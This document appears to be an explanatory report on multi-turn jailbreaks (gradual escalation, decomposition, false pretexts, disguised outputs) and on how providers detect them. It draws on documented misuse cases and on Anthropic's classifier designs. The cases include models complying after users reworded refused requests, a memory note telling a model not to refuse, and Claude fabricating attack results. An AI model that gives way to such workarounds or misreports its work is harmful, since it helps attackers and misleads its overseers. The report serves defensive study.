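# Detecting prompt sequences and workarounds that lead deployed language models to unsafe outputs

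## What is a workaround made of several prompts, and who watches for it?

A deployed language model is a text-generating AI system in public or commercial use, such as OpenAI's ChatGPT or Anthropic's Claude. The provider, the company that runs the model, limits what it will produce, and so does the deployer, a company that builds a tool on the model for its own users. A workaround, which researchers usually call a jailbreak, is any way of phrasing, ordering or distributing requests that gets the model to produce what those limits are meant to prevent. Some workarounds fit into one message. Others use a prompt sequence, several prompts that serve one goal, and are harder to catch because each prompt may look harmless. *SpecGuard* (2026), a paper on monitoring such dialogues, describes the malicious intent as a property of the whole dialogue rather than of any single message. Anyone trying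 to detect that intent therefore needs access to several messages and has to read them together.

### The limits on a model in service

The first layer of protection is safety training, in which the provider trains the model before release to decline some requests. Both OpenAI and Anthropic publish the behaviour they train towards. OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) separates hard rules, which neither a deployer nor a user can override, from defaults, which they can. No instruction permits the model to help make a bomb, but a user who asks to be roasted will generally get a roast, despite a default against abuse. OpenAI notes that the model can rely only on what is observable in the current interaction, which rarely reveals the user's full situation or intent. Pramod, Oldfield and Bibi (2026), in *Towards a Unified Misuse Monitoring Benchmark*, call safety training brittle.

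The deployer adds its own instructions, normally in a system prompt, which precedes the conversation and may not be visible to users. Anthropic's *Claude’s Constitution* (2026) allows deployers to confine the model to their line of business, and gives the example of an airline that tells its assistant not to discuss the weather. Going outside these limits is often harmless. The blogger thezvi, in *Open Problems With Claude's Constitution*, quotes a passage under which an assistant for one software product can typically help with a general coding question unless the deployer has told it not to. The safety concern is unsafe deviation, meaning an output or action that is both harmful and outside what the deployer meant to allow.

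Monitors are separate systems that read a model's inputs and outputs and flag or block what looks unsafe. Anthropic's *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers* reports that jailbreak attempts succeeded 86% of the time against a model with safety training alone, and 4.4% of the time once the company's first classifiers screened its inputs and outputs. Anthropic was testing its own product, but the gap is large enough that the classifiers would still show a benefit even if the results were considerably biased in their favour.

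Finally, account rules can penalise repeated attempts, whereas a refusal alone leaves the user free to try again. OpenAI lists attempts to circumvent its safeguards among the uses its policies may prohibit. With GPT-5, it began to sort requests by risk. An organisation that repeatedly reaches the high thresholds gets an error and a warning email, and it loses access to the model if the requests continue past a set period, usually seven days.

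### What the provider and the deployer can see

A deployer often knows who its customers are, from sign-ins or orders, and can keep their conversations, but it cannot see what the same people ask in other products. The provider receives traffic from a great many products but mostly does not know who is behind it. With safety identifiers, the deployer attaches a stable code to each end user's requests, so the provider can tell that forty requests came from one person without learning who that person is. According to Vercel's *AI Gateway Safety Identifiers*, OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta can all receive such codes. OpenAI recommends them but does not require them.

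What the provider can see also depends on what it keeps. By default, OpenAI stores abuse-monitoring logs for its API, the interface through which deployers send requests, for up to 30 days. These logs may contain prompts, responses and classifier results. Customers approved for zero data retention have their content left out of the logs, and they become responsible for holding their own users to the rules. By contrast, Anthropic's help page *Covered Models* says that data from its most capable models is kept for at least 30 days by default, because some misuse becomes detectable only across many requests.

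Many customers in regulated industries found that hard to accept, and both companies have since announced a compromise in which the logs can stay in storage the customer controls while automated systems search them. OpenAI's *Offering Zero Data Retention for frontier models* (2026) describes a scheme in which OpenAI learns an alert's category and severity and the customer receives the full alert. Anthropic's *Developing Enterprise Frontier Safeguards with our customers* describes a system that also sends flags straight to the customer, whose own staff can review them. So for some of the most sensitive business traffic, the people who read a suspicious conversation will work for the deployer. But The Next Web's *OpenAI previews Private Safety Processing to keep zero data retention* points out that zero retention never applied to ChatGPT's Free, Plus, Go and Pro plans. For these consumer plans,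 OpenAI is both provider and deployer.

### Five turns with a support assistant

Suppose a maker of home safes puts an assistant on its website. The system prompt tells it to help with installation, batteries and warranties, and never to explain how to open a safe without the code. Owners who have lost their code must call the service line with proof of purchase. A user asks how to open one of the safes without the code. The assistant declines and gives the service line's number.

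The user tries again and gets the answer in five turns (a turn is one user message with its reply). The user first asks what happens when the batteries run flat, then what a technician does when an owner has lost the code, which the assistant answers in outline. In the third turn, the user claims to have just joined the company's service team and asks for more detail, for training. The fourth message asks about one component that the technician works on, without mentioning opening anything. In the fifth, the user asks for the technician's whole visit written up as a cake recipe, with kitchen words in place of the parts of the lock, and the assistant writes it. Anyone who has the earlier turns can translate the recipe back into instructions for opening a safe that may belong to somebody else.

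The conversation as a whole is a gradual escalation towards the forbidden request. Crescendo, a published attack method, works this way. According to *Does the Unsafe Gradient Survive a Conversation?* (2026), no single turn in a Crescendo attack looks unsafe, and the harmful content appears only after enough shared context has built up.

The question about a single component is an example of decomposition, in which the user splits a forbidden task into requests that each look permissible and then combines the answers. Pramod and colleagues define decomposition as a set of requests that together accomplish the harmful goal, though none does so alone. The harmful tasks in their benchmark break into three to thirteen pieces, with a median of seven.

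Falsely claiming to work for the company is a pretext that changes what a request appears to be for. The model usually can't check the claim. Anthropic discusses a user who says she is a nurse and asks about overdoses, and considers it difficult to decide how much to believe her, since someone who isn't a nurse could write the same sentence.

The cake recipe is a disguised answer. The user gets the model to encode its output so that the text looks innocent to anyone who reads it without the request. Anthropic's testers got past the company's earlier classifiers this way by having the model replace the names of chemicals with harmless words.

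These four names overlap, and other lists exist. According to *Does the Unsafe Gradient Survive a Conversation?*, MHJ groups its 537 human-written multi-turn jailbreaks under seven tactics, including obfuscation, request framing and direct requests. For detection, the exact taxonomy matters less than where the evidence lies: in the drift of the conversation, the combined content of its parts, a claim nobody can verify, or the relation between a question and its answer.

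A sequence of prompts can be innocent. "Prompt chaining", the common name for sending prompts in series, is also an ordinary engineering technique in which a developer splits a job into steps and feeds each answer into the next prompt, for instance to extract the complaints from a pile of emails, sort them and draft replies. Customers also ask follow-up questions. Somebody with a flat battery and a locked safe might send the first two messages of the example for honest reasons. A monitor that flagged every run of narrow, related requests would flag a large part of ordinary use.

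A user's workaround also differs from prompt injection, in which a third party plants instructions in a document or tool result that the model reads while working for someone else. If the safe maker's assistant could open attachments, a stranger might hide a line in a PDF telling the assistant to forward the customer's details. The customer who uploads that PDF has done nothing wrong, so monitoring only the user's messages would miss the attack, and penalizing the account would punish the victim. Claude can defend against injection by treating instructions inside documents and tool results as information, as Anthropic wants it to, but a user's instructions do carry authority, and a workaround exploits that authority.

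### What a monitor can judge

The smallest unit is the message, which is one prompt or one answer. Judged by itself, the last prompt in the example looks like a request for a cake recipe, and the reply looks like a recipe. An exchange is a prompt and its answer judged together in context, which could let a monitor detect that the kitchen words stand for parts of a lock. A conversation is the whole series of turns. *Scalable Hierarchical Attention Transformers for Multi-Turn Jailbreak Detection in Long Conversations* (2026) uses this unit and gives each conversation a single likelihood of being a jailbreak, which the operator compares with a single threshold.

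The account is the largest unit, and the only one that would connect the safe maker's refusal on a Monday with a new conversation on the Thursday. But one business account may serve thousands of end users, and one person may open several accounts, so linkage, a service's ability to tell that several conversations or accounts belong to one actor, is a separate problem. A stateless monitor checks each request on its own, so monitoring larger units requires a stateful one, which keeps a record of earlier requests. The disputes over data retention are about that record.

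### How to measure a monitor

Imagine that a monitor has judged 1,000 conversations, and that reviewers have established which of them were really harmful. The counts are invented.

| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful | 80 | 20 | 100 |
| Harmless | 45 | 855 | 900 |
| Total | 125 | 875 | 1,000 |

Recall is the share of harmful items that the monitor flags, 80 of 100, or 80%. The false positive rate is the share of harmless items that it flags, 45 of 900, or 5%. Precision is the share of flagged items that are harmful, 80 of 125, or 64%. Precision would be far lower on real traffic, where misuse is much rarer than one conversation in ten.

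None of these figures is very informative alone. *Jailbreak Detection on Large Language Models via Contrastive Prototype Structures* (2026) reports on a classifier that flagged every conversation in a multi-turn test, harmful or harmless, which gave it a recall of 100%. Because 63% of the test conversations were harmful, its accuracy (the share of all conversations it judged correctly) and its precision were both 63%. That precision is almost the same as that of the much more useful monitor in the table. The detector that the paper proposes did better when it scored messages in context. It flagged 51% of the harmless conversations when it scored each user message in isolation. Including the user's earlier messages lowered that to 22%, which is still high, and raised recall from about 94% to 96%.

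Most monitors return a score, and someone has to choose the threshold above which it counts as a flag. A lower threshold catches more harm but also flags more innocent people. AUC (area under the curve) describes a detector without fixing a threshold. It is the probability that the detector scores a random harmful item above a random harmless one, so 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. Pramod and colleagues found that monitors that judged a conversation's content reached an AUC of only 0.52 on prompt injection. Monitors that judged the actions of the agent (a model that can use tools) reached 0.99 on the same attacks and 0.95 on decomposition.

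A monitor can have a high AUC and still perform poorly at the thresholds a service could actually use, because AUC covers every threshold, including those that would stop half of all honest users. Pramod and colleagues therefore also report recall with the false positive rate held below 10%. They avoid F1, a common score that combines precision and recall, because it changes with the proportion of harmful items in the test. Even 10% is high by commercial standards. Anthropic reports that its newer classifiers refused 0.05% of harmless queries in a month of traffic to Claude Sonnet 4.5. The comparison is loose, since a flag for review disturbs a user less than a refusal does, and the benchmark's rate is per long agent run while Anthropic's is per query. But the two rates differ by a factor of 200, and a monitor with excellent recall at a 10% false positive rate may catch very little at 0.05%.

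## What has been found in real use?

Investigators have documented real users who relied on most of the same methods as the safe maker's invented customer. Some of the evidence comes from providers, which publish accounts of users they have caught and banned. The rest comes from security researchers, who sometimes obtain the prompt logs that coding tools leave on an attacker's computer. Those logs can include attempts the provider never noticed.

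### What providers choose to publish

Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (September 2026) describes operations the company disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026. It covers seven areas of harm: cyber operations, influence operations, surveillance, fraud, biological misuse, conventional weapons, and distillation, which means collecting a model's answers in bulk to train a competing model. Except in one distillation case, the users worked with Claude's Haiku, Sonnet and Opus models, so the report contains little about misuse of the more capable Fable and Mythos models.

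Anthropic picked these cases because they were notable or new, and it warns that they are not typical, so they can't be used to estimate how common a method is. A provider also can't report on the people it failed to detect, and the workarounds that attracted the least attention are the most likely to be missing. Anthropic also has a commercial interest. According to a news story carried by the radio station WDBO, the company was planning to go public in the autumn, and the report came out two days after one of its researchers announced his resignation over how AI companies, including Anthropic, were developing the technology.

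Still, the report describes several failures of Anthropic's own safeguards, which a company concerned only with its image would probably have left out. Outsiders had also seen some of the same activity. Anthropic describes Russian spies who tampered with hotel Wi-Fi to reach guests' devices, and notes that Microsoft had published a report on that method in July 2026. In another case, a customer was using Claude to build a surveillance product that closely matched one the journalism network Forbidden Stories had described in 2023.

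### A spying campaign presented as security testing

The earliest case in this section dates from September 2025. According to Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025), a Chinese state-sponsored group used Claude Code, the company's coding agent, to attack roughly 30 organisations, including technology companies, financial institutions, chemical manufacturers and government agencies. Anthropic confirmed that a handful of the attacks succeeded.

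The operators told Claude that they worked for legitimate security firms and that it was helping with defensive testing. They had also built a program that divided each attack into small technical jobs, such as scanning a network or checking whether a password worked, and gave these to separate instances of Claude. Security firms routinely commission such jobs, so each one looked legitimate by itself. The plan connecting them was in the attackers' program, which tracked progress and assembled the results. No instance of Claude had access to the whole plan, and a stateless monitor would not have had it either.

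The pretext worked long enough for the group to launch its campaign, but the sustained nature of the attack eventually led to the group's detection. Anthropic estimates that Claude did 80 to 90% of the tactical work without human direction. At its peak, the program sent thousands of requests, several per second. People don't type that fast, but plenty of legitimate software sends requests at that rate, so speed alone would have been weak evidence. Anthropic spent the next ten days mapping the operation. It banned accounts as it found them, notified affected organisations and worked with the authorities. Afterwards it improved its classifiers for cyber misuse and began to prototype systems for detecting autonomous attacks earlier.

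Claude's own account of the attack often overstated what it had found and was sometimes made up. It listed passwords that didn't work and presented public information as an important discovery. The attackers had to check its results, and anyone who later reads such a transcript has to do the same, because a theft recorded as successful may have failed.

### Malware and missile software in small pieces

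Anthropic's 2026 report also describes decomposition in cases where the user was building software rather than breaking into networks. One Iranian user wanted tools for spying on people inside Iran, including malware that recorded keystrokes and took screenshots, and fake login pages that passed on the passwords people entered. The user worked through free accounts set up as 16 separate one-person organisations, and split the projects into web-development requests that were individually harmless. Login forms, for example, are a common request to coding models, and these were malicious because of where they sent the passwords.

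Anthropic reports that Claude refused nine out of ten of this user's openly malicious requests. Its safeguards performed less consistently once the user split the work across later, smaller sessions. The company gives no refusal rate for these fragments, so the size of the drop is unknown, but a drop would be expected if the safeguards responded mainly to what was visible in each session. Anthropic banned the accounts, used the findings to adjust its safeguards, and shared them with outside partners. It does not explain how it first identified the user.

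A group in northern Yemen used the method to try to develop guidance software for a rocket and several missiles, one with an intended range of more than 2,000 km. They concealed what the software was for and split the work so that no single session revealed their full intent. They also ran several instances of Claude side by side, with one writing code, another doing research and a third checking the code. Much of this work can pass for civilian, because the group started from an open-source autopilot and software that keeps a vehicle stable in flight has many peaceful uses.

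Claude's safeguards blocked many but not all of the group's requests. Anthropic found the group through an internal investigation into suspected weapons development, which suggests that analysts were already searching for this kind of activity. It banned the accounts and passed on what it knew. By then the group had test-fired a guided rocket. The test appears to have failed, and within hours the group asked Claude to help work out why. The group had also built a simulation toolkit that runs offline, so it could still use the toolkit after the bans.

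Some harmful tasks already consist of small, ordinary requests, so the user doesn't need to split them up. A procurement manager at a Moscow design bureau used Claude to buy goods with both civilian and military uses, apparently for Russian government and defence customers. The work involved requests for quotes, tender documents and supplier searches. Anthropic describes each of these as mundane on its own and calls this sort of activity particularly difficult to identify. But the manager also had Claude write briefings for his director that openly described the purchases as a way around European trade controls. A single briefing would have been enough to raise suspicion, even though the requests for quotes alone gave little sign of a problem. Anthropic banned him and set up extra monitoring in case he opened new accounts.

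### Asking again after a refusal

Several users in the same report tried a much simpler method, rewording a request that Claude had refused. One user, who was connected with local security authorities in China, asked for a weekly report on people likely to cause political trouble. Claude refused, but when the user prompted it again, it produced guidance that named ten private citizens and proposed measures against them, such as coercive summonses and close monitoring of their movements. On a related account, Claude complied across many sessions without any intervention. Anthropic concedes that its safeguards worked inconsistently. It banned the accounts and is using the cases to develop new safeguards and train its models.

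A technology company in Istanbul sold access to a platform for manipulating elections, aimed mainly at Malaysia. The platform's operators wanted Claude's help with about a thousand fake social media accounts and with invented dossiers on an opposition politician. Claude identified one dossier as material for political defamation and objected to wording that suggested a psychological operation. The operators then negotiated more innocent wording and kept building the same thing. Anthropic detected the operators' Claude account internally, removed it and used what it found to trace the rest of the network.

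A Russian propaganda operation at a radio station in the Central African Republic did much the same. It used Claude to score its journalists' articles, partly on their politics, and to recommend whom to keep and whom to fire. When Claude pointed out the political weighting, the user gave the criteria neutral names and kept the scoring. Anthropic's first lead was a tip from an outside project, All Eyes on Wagner, which investigates the Russian mercenary group. Anthropic removed the account and built automated detections for similar behaviour.

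In all three cases, the user stated the purpose openly in a request that the model refused, then reworded the request in a way that hid the purpose. A reviewer who saw only the reworded request and its answer would miss the best evidence of what the user wanted. But many people reword a request because the model misunderstood them or was too cautious, so a second attempt after a refusal is only a reason to look more closely.

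### Scientists who kept their purpose vague

The biology cases are the hardest to judge, because the users were working scientists and the research had possible medical uses. Anthropic describes five of these cases without naming the institutions or countries. It does not claim that any of the scientists meant harm.

In May 2026, one of Anthropic's classifiers blocked a request for help with a grant application. The project was gain-of-function research, which gives an organism a new or stronger property, on chikungunya, a mosquito-borne virus that can cause severe pain and fever for months. Such work can help with vaccines, but it can also make a virus more dangerous. The application gave the impression that the researchers were civilians, but the work was planned at a military institute. The classifier had already stopped every exchange connected with the request, so an automatic system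 would have had nothing left to do. Anthropic's staff investigated further because of the combination of the subject and the institute.

Anthropic found a platform that gave dozens of life scientists access to Claude from countries where Anthropic does not offer it. The platform routed its traffic through the United States and used a service with zero data retention. Its developer also built a fallback that sent any request Claude was likely to refuse to a competitor's model. Claude wrote much of the code for this fallback because the developer had presented the task as a fix for excessive refusals. Anthropic banned the accounts and shared its findings with the other AI companies affected, but the operator was back within days. Claude later helped edit papers from the chikungunya project. By then, the papers described the changes to the virus mainly as a loss of function.

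Another researcher, studying how bird flu adapts to mammals, exchanged thousands of messages with Claude over several weeks. All of them went to Sonnet 4 and Haiku 4.5, which belong to Anthropic's weakest class of models and have lighter safeguards. Anthropic treats this as a success for its classifiers, because they kept the researcher away from the stronger models, and it estimates that Claude's help was mostly clerical. That seems a fair assessment of the harm avoided, but the case is less reassuring about detection, because the researcher could continue for weeks by choosing a model with lighter safeguards.

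The classifier mostly let the remaining three projects through. One customer of a reseller had Opus 5 draft an entire grant application on orthopoxviruses, the family that includes smallpox, in about an hour. The stated aim was to weaken the virus, and the classifier did not block the work. More than a dozen unrelated people were using the same account, so its history would have revealed little about any one of them. The last two researchers worked on venoms and toxins, largely with therapeutic aims, and one of them told Claude to keep the identity of the agents vague in progress reports for a national research programme. The classifier allowed the venom and toxin work by design, because it is meant to keep novices away from known weapons that could cause a catastrophe. Anthropic banned both researchers for using Claude from an unsupported region, which it could do without judging their intent.

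Anthropic treats hidden locations and vague descriptions as signs that the researchers knew their work was sensitive. But anyone in an unsupported country has to hide their location to use Claude for any purpose, and scientists often keep unpublished work confidential. The vague progress reports are somewhat stronger evidence because they concealed the particular facts a safety reviewer would want to know, but a wish for confidentiality could explain them too.

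Susan Monarez, a microbiologist and former director of the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, reviewed the report before its release. According to The New York Times' *Anthropic says it blocked possible efforts to build biological weapons*, she considered it real-world evidence that bad actors were covertly trying to use advanced AI to improve their chances of building harmful pathogens. Her conclusion goes further than what Anthropic says about the individual scientists.

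The company also searched 30 days of activity linked to institutions of states it considers adversarial. It found roughly 35 research efforts. Most were ordinary civilian science, but an unspecified number had notable potential for misuse. A monitor that flagged all 35 would have had low precision, even though the traffic was selected for its suspicious origin.

Anthropic concludes that in fields like these a classifier can't reliably identify the user's intent, so it can't allow beneficial uses while preventing harmful ones. It wants providers to verify their users' identities, keep enough data to recognise misuse, and offer the most advanced biological capabilities only to people they trust. The cases support this, particularly the one in which zero data retention hid the traffic. But Anthropic is not a neutral party, because the cases also support data-retention rules that its commercial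 customers were already resisting.

### Logs from the attackers' own computers

*Keep going bro, you've got this*, a study by Talos, the threat-intelligence group of the network company Cisco, draws on records of attackers' prompts. Tools such as Claude Code, Codex, Cursor and Gemini leave these records on the computers that run them, and Axios' *Hackers' AI chat logs reveal evolving tactics* (2026) reports that the attackers had accidentally exposed theirs online. The study therefore covers several companies' models and does not depend on any provider having noticed the user.

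Talos found that many attackers claimed to own the equipment they were attacking, and the model often accepted this without proof. Others called their work a bug bounty, in which a company pays outsiders to find flaws in its systems, or a capture-the-flag exercise, which is a hacking contest. Attackers also split risky work across sessions and files. *Cybercriminals Bypass AI Safety Controls by Splitting Malicious Tasks* (Mascellino, 2026), which summarises the study, reports that the pattern held across models and platforms. Talos found no elaborate encoding or other sophisticated tricks.

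In one log, a user with little programming knowledge asked for a tool that could flood a network with traffic, supposedly to test the protection on a home network. The model asked some questions about the target and then supplied a basic tool. The user mentioned Android televisions only later, and seemed to control nearly 2,000 of them already. The model then began to object, and kept objecting when the user insisted that the devices were virtual machines. Its reluctance to continue was the only thing that stopped the user, and it was a real obstacle because the user couldn't repair the software alone.

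Another user planned to find out which of tens of millions of email addresses were still active by sending each one a message about a supposed account update. The model first called the plan "phishing-adjacent" because the recipients had no such account. The user then claimed that the recipients were former members of his own website, and the model reversed its position based on that claim alone. It also made up an explanation, which the user hadn't offered, for why the lists had other companies' names. Cisco Talos checked the site's history and found complaints from 2009 to 2011 that it had harvested people's address books, which made the claim much less believable. A monitor with access only to the conversation could have detected that the list names contradicted the user's claim, but it could not have found the old complaints.

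Some users placed the pretext where it would apply to every conversation. A Russian-speaking fraudster wrote into the model's persistent memory, the notes that some tools carry over between sessions, that all targets were approved in advance and that the model should not refuse on ethical grounds. A monitor therefore has to read the memory as well as the user's messages, because the most incriminating text may not appear in the messages.

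The most thorough use of decomposition was Hephaestus, a toolkit that carried out break-ins from start to finish without human help, mainly in Southeast Asia. Its makers described tasks with neutral verbs and divided the work among more than a dozen specialised agents and 15 written procedures, so that no agent had the full objective. Cisco Talos found little or no sign that the models resisted. The design closely resembles that of the 2025 espionage campaign, but in this case outside researchers discovered the operation from files the operators had left behind.

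The logs also include a researcher whom Talos judged to be legitimate. This person had set up a workspace for a private bug bounty, listing the permitted targets, the excluded tests and the payment for each kind of flaw, and used a model to produce more than 40 findings. Yet most of the individual requests would have looked like an attacker's, and an attacker could also write the permission that set them apart.

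Cisco Talos concludes that the models' safeguards "did not provide much protection". The cases make that plausible, but the sample probably exaggerates how weak the safeguards were, because users who give up after the first refusal leave much shorter logs than those who succeed, or none at all. Some refusals did have an effect. In several conversations the model demanded proof of authorisation before testing a company's systems, although repeating the words "bug bounty" was sometimes enough to get past this. One user who was targeting Telegram apps met so much resistance that he switched to an uncensored model, which did the work. Cisco Talos counts this case as a failure, but it was a limited success for the first provider, although the user moved to a model that may not have been monitored.

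In a smaller investigation with similar findings, Reuters and the security company Gambit examined Russian-speaking hackers' conversations with Cursor's coding agent during attacks on seven companies. eSecurity Planet's *Russian-Speaking Hackers Used Cursor AI in Attacks on Seven Companies, Report Says* reports that many commands failed at first and that the hackers refined their instructions until some worked. A director at Gambit guessed that the agent had made the hackers 30 to 50% faster.

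### Where each case came to notice

Two more of Anthropic's cases involved text that would have looked ordinary to almost any reader. A user in Kenya requested political tweets in batches of exactly 50, written to sound like spontaneous comments from ordinary citizens. The same template was also used to advertise shops. Anthropic began investigating after OpenAI sent it a tip about repeat offenders on OpenAI's platform, then removed the account and built detections for the pattern.

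The other case involved a Chinese studio that ran more than 20 dating apps and advertised the people on them as human. Over two weeks in April 2026, Claude played more than 4,700 characters in conversations with at least 25,000 people. The studio was the deployer, and its system prompt resembled that of any companion app. Anthropic notes that neither the deception nor the way the studio made money from it could be seen in any single exchange. Anthropic banned the studio's accounts, most of which belonged to networks that resell access to Claude. It says its general checks for account abuse often catch such accounts.

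The table sorts the cases by the unit, such as a single request or a whole conversation, in which someone first noticed a problem. Much of Anthropic's report mentions only "internal investigations" or "internal detections", which could mean anything from one flagged message to a search through months of traffic, and the table marks those rows accordingly. The chikungunya case is the only one in which detection clearly began with a single request. The flooding tool is the only case in which the course of a conversation exposed the user, and there the model objected too late.

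| Case | Unit at which noticed | What drew attention | Reported by |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chikungunya grant application | Single request | A classifier blocked it | Anthropic |
| Network-flooding tool | Conversation | The model objected after supplying the basic tool | Cisco Talos |
| Espionage campaign, 2025 | Activity over many requests | The sustained nature of the attack | Anthropic |
| Kenyan political tweets | Outside the service | A tip from OpenAI | Anthropic |
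| Central African radio propaganda | Outside the service | A tip from All Eyes on Wagner | Anthropic |
| Bulk email, fraudster's memory notes, Hephaestus | Outside the service | Files on the operators' own systems | Cisco Talos |
| Missile guidance software in Yemen | Not stated | An internal investigation into weapons development | Anthropic |
| Election platform aimed at Malaysia | Not stated | Internal detections | Anthropic |
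| Iranian surveillance malware | Not stated | Not stated | Anthropic |
| Chinese list of ten citizens | Not stated | Not stated | Anthropic |
| Dating apps | Not stated | Not stated | Anthropic |

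## Why do checks on single messages miss these sequences, and what does reading the whole exchange add?

A workaround may get through even when a provider filters prompts and answers separately, if the harm comes from the combination of the two, as it did in the last turn of the safe maker's conversation. *LLM Defenses Are Not Robust to Multi-Turn Human Jailbreaks yet* (Li, Han and colleagues, 2024) reported that human testers working over several turns succeeded more than 70% of the time against defences that automated single-prompt attacks had beaten less than 10% of the time.

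*Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) describes two kinds of attack that defeated Anthropic's pair of filters. In a reconstruction attack, the user scatters pieces of a forbidden question through a long, harmless text, such as a program's source code, and asks the model to join the pieces and answer. Most of the text that the prompt filter checks is then harmless. In an output obfuscation attack, the user has the model disguise its answer, as in the cake recipe. An attacker who combines the two can keep openly harmful text out of both the prompt and the answer.

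Such disguises also make the model's answers less accurate, and so less useful to the attacker. Without a disguise, Claude Opus 4 scored 74.2% on GPQA Diamond, a set of very hard science questions. Its score fell to 49% under one attack and 32.3% under another. But the gap between the two attacks suggests that people could find other disguises that reduce accuracy less.

### Training a classifier on written rules

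Both generations of Anthropic's Constitutional Classifiers start from a "constitution", a list of permitted and forbidden kinds of content written in ordinary language. This is separate from *Claude's Constitution*, which describes how the model should behave. *Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2025) gives a chemistry example in which the rules permit explanations of high-school chemistry and forbid help with acquiring or purifying restricted chemicals. The permitted list is meant to stop the classifier from refusing harmless questions on a sensitive subject.

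A language model without refusal training then writes questions under each rule, and both harmful and harmless answers to them. The developers translate and paraphrase this material and rewrite some of it in the style of known jailbreaks. They also have a model invent new attacks, including some spanning several turns. They add harmless questions from contractors so that the classifier learns what ordinary requests look like. Since the examples come from the rules, Anthropic can respond to a new kind of misuse by adding a rule and generating more examples, without waiting for real attacks. However, invented prompts may differ from what people really type, and Cunningham and colleagues list more realistic training data among their future improvements.

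The first generation, from early 2025, had one classifier for prompts and another for answers. As the model wrote each token (a word or part of a word), the answer classifier estimated the probability that the finished answer would be harmful and stopped the answer if the estimate passed a threshold. A user might agree on a code with the model, so the developers trained the prompt classifier to block attempts to set one up. A reconstruction attack gets past the prompt classifier by hiding the attempt.

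Anthropic invited 405 people to attack a prototype, and about 183 actively took part, spending an estimated 4,720 hours in total. They were looking for a universal jailbreak, a single method that gets detailed answers to nearly any question in a forbidden subject. They tried to get answers to ten questions about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, for a top reward of $15,000. No submitted method got answers to all ten that were even half as detailed as an unprotected model's. However, the prototype would have refused about 44% of Claude.ai traffic, which would make it of little practical use.

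An improved version, trained to block information on chemical weapons, produced the drop in successful attacks from 86% to 4.4% mentioned earlier. It increased the computing needed by 23.7% and raised the refusal rate by 0.38 percentage points in a sample of 5,000 conversations, though the rise in refusals was not statistically significant. Anthropic's *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025) describes a week-long public test that followed, in which 339 people had more than 300,000 interactions with a protected model. Four participants got past the protections on all eight questions, one of them with a universal jailbreak. The successful methods included ciphers and harmless substitutes for dangerous words, both of which can defeat a filter that reads only the answer. An automatic grader told participants when an answer contained enough detail, which is help a real attacker would lack.

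### Checking the answer against the prompt

For the second generation, Anthropic replaced the separate filters with an exchange classifier. It first reads the prompt alone, then checks the answer in small batches of tokens as the model writes, along with the conversation that led to it. This helps against reconstruction attacks because the model often reassembles the hidden question at the start of its answer, where the classifier can read it. It also makes code words easier to recognise, because they are usually explained in the prompt.

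Anthropic's existing prompt classifier, fine-tuned from the small model Claude Haiku 3.5, worked well without a new training method when the developers also gave it the answers. It cost about 50% more to run than the old pair of separate prompt and answer classifiers, because the old answer classifier was a smaller model.

Cunningham and colleagues compared the exchange classifier with a rebuilt version of the first-generation system. They counted high-risk vulnerabilities, meaning attack methods that got answers to more than five of eight target questions with at least half the detail an unprotected model gave. Testers found 13 in 695,000 queries to the old system and two in 226,000 queries to the new one, roughly half as many per query. Four of the 13 worked on all eight questions and took an average of 27 hours to find. The new system had one such vulnerability, which took 100 hours to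 find. The two systems protected different Claude models, though the researchers think this made little difference.

### Saving the expensive check for suspicious exchanges

Anthropic's next step was a cascade, in which a classifier that uses little compute reads every exchange and passes only suspicious ones to a more accurate classifier that uses more compute. Many false alarms from the first classifier are acceptable because each leads to another check rather than a refusal.

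In this invented example, a service handles a million exchanges a day. Running an accurate classifier on all of them, at $2 per thousand, would cost $2,000 a day. A lighter classifier costs 20 cents per thousand and escalates 5% of exchanges, or 50,000, to the accurate one. This cascade costs $200 a day for the first check and $100 for the second, or $300 in total. In general, the cost per exchange is the price of the first check plus the price of the second multiplied by the share of exchanges escalated.

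The 50,000 escalated exchanges include 190 of the 200 harmful ones. If the accurate classifier flags 90% of those 190 and 1% of the harmless exchanges that reach it, the service ends up with 171 correct flags and 498 false ones, for a recall of 85.5% and a false positive rate of about 0.05%. About three in four flags are still mistakes because harmful exchanges are so rare. The accurate classifier cannot catch the ten harmful exchanges that the light classifier did not escalate, so designers set the light classifier's threshold low.

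In Anthropic's first cascade, the light classifier used about a third as much compute as the accurate one and escalated around 10% of traffic. Because it ran on every exchange, it accounted for roughly 77% of the total compute. The whole system used 5.4 times less compute than the exchange classifier, but a newer version of the accurate classifier would have cut compute threefold by itself, so everything else contributed a factor of only 1.8.

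Testers in the reward programme found five high-risk vulnerabilities in 569,000 queries, almost the same rate as for the exchange classifier. None of these methods got the system to answer all eight questions in as much detail as an unprotected model would. But expert testers outside the programme found universal jailbreaks for this system, using automated tools and a lot of effort. The programme testers' failure to find one is therefore weak evidence about what a determined specialist could do.

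### Reusing the model's own calculations

The light classifier accounted for most of the remaining computation, and Anthropic replaced it with a linear probe. As a language model processes text, each layer computes a long list of numbers, called activations, for every token. A linear probe multiplies each number by a learned weight and adds up the results to get a score for harm. The model computes the activations anyway, so the probe adds very little computation. Cunningham and colleagues calculate that a probe on all layers of Gemma 3 27B, an open model from Google, would need about 377,000 operations per token. A separate classifier with four billion parameters would need about eight billion, or 21,000 times as many.

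Training such a probe is awkward because each label applies to a whole exchange, while the probe has to score every token. Two exchanges might open with the same harmless paragraph, and only one later turn harmful. Ordinary training would push the score for that paragraph towards 50%, since half of the exchanges containing it are labelled harmful. Anthropic instead weights each position by the exponential of its current score. A position that scores 2 then counts about 150 times as much as one that scores −3, so the probe is barely penalised for rating the harmless opening as harmless. It is heavily penalised for a high score anywhere in a harmless exchange, which makes sense when a single flag can end the answer. During training, Anthropic also averages the scores over 16 neighbouring tokens so that one odd word does not cause a false alarm.

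In a test on about 7,000 exchanges from testers whose attempts were not used in training, the probe missed roughly 1.4% of the attacks. That was almost as few as a classifier fine-tuned from Claude Haiku 4.5 missed, but the probe flagged more harmless scientific requests.

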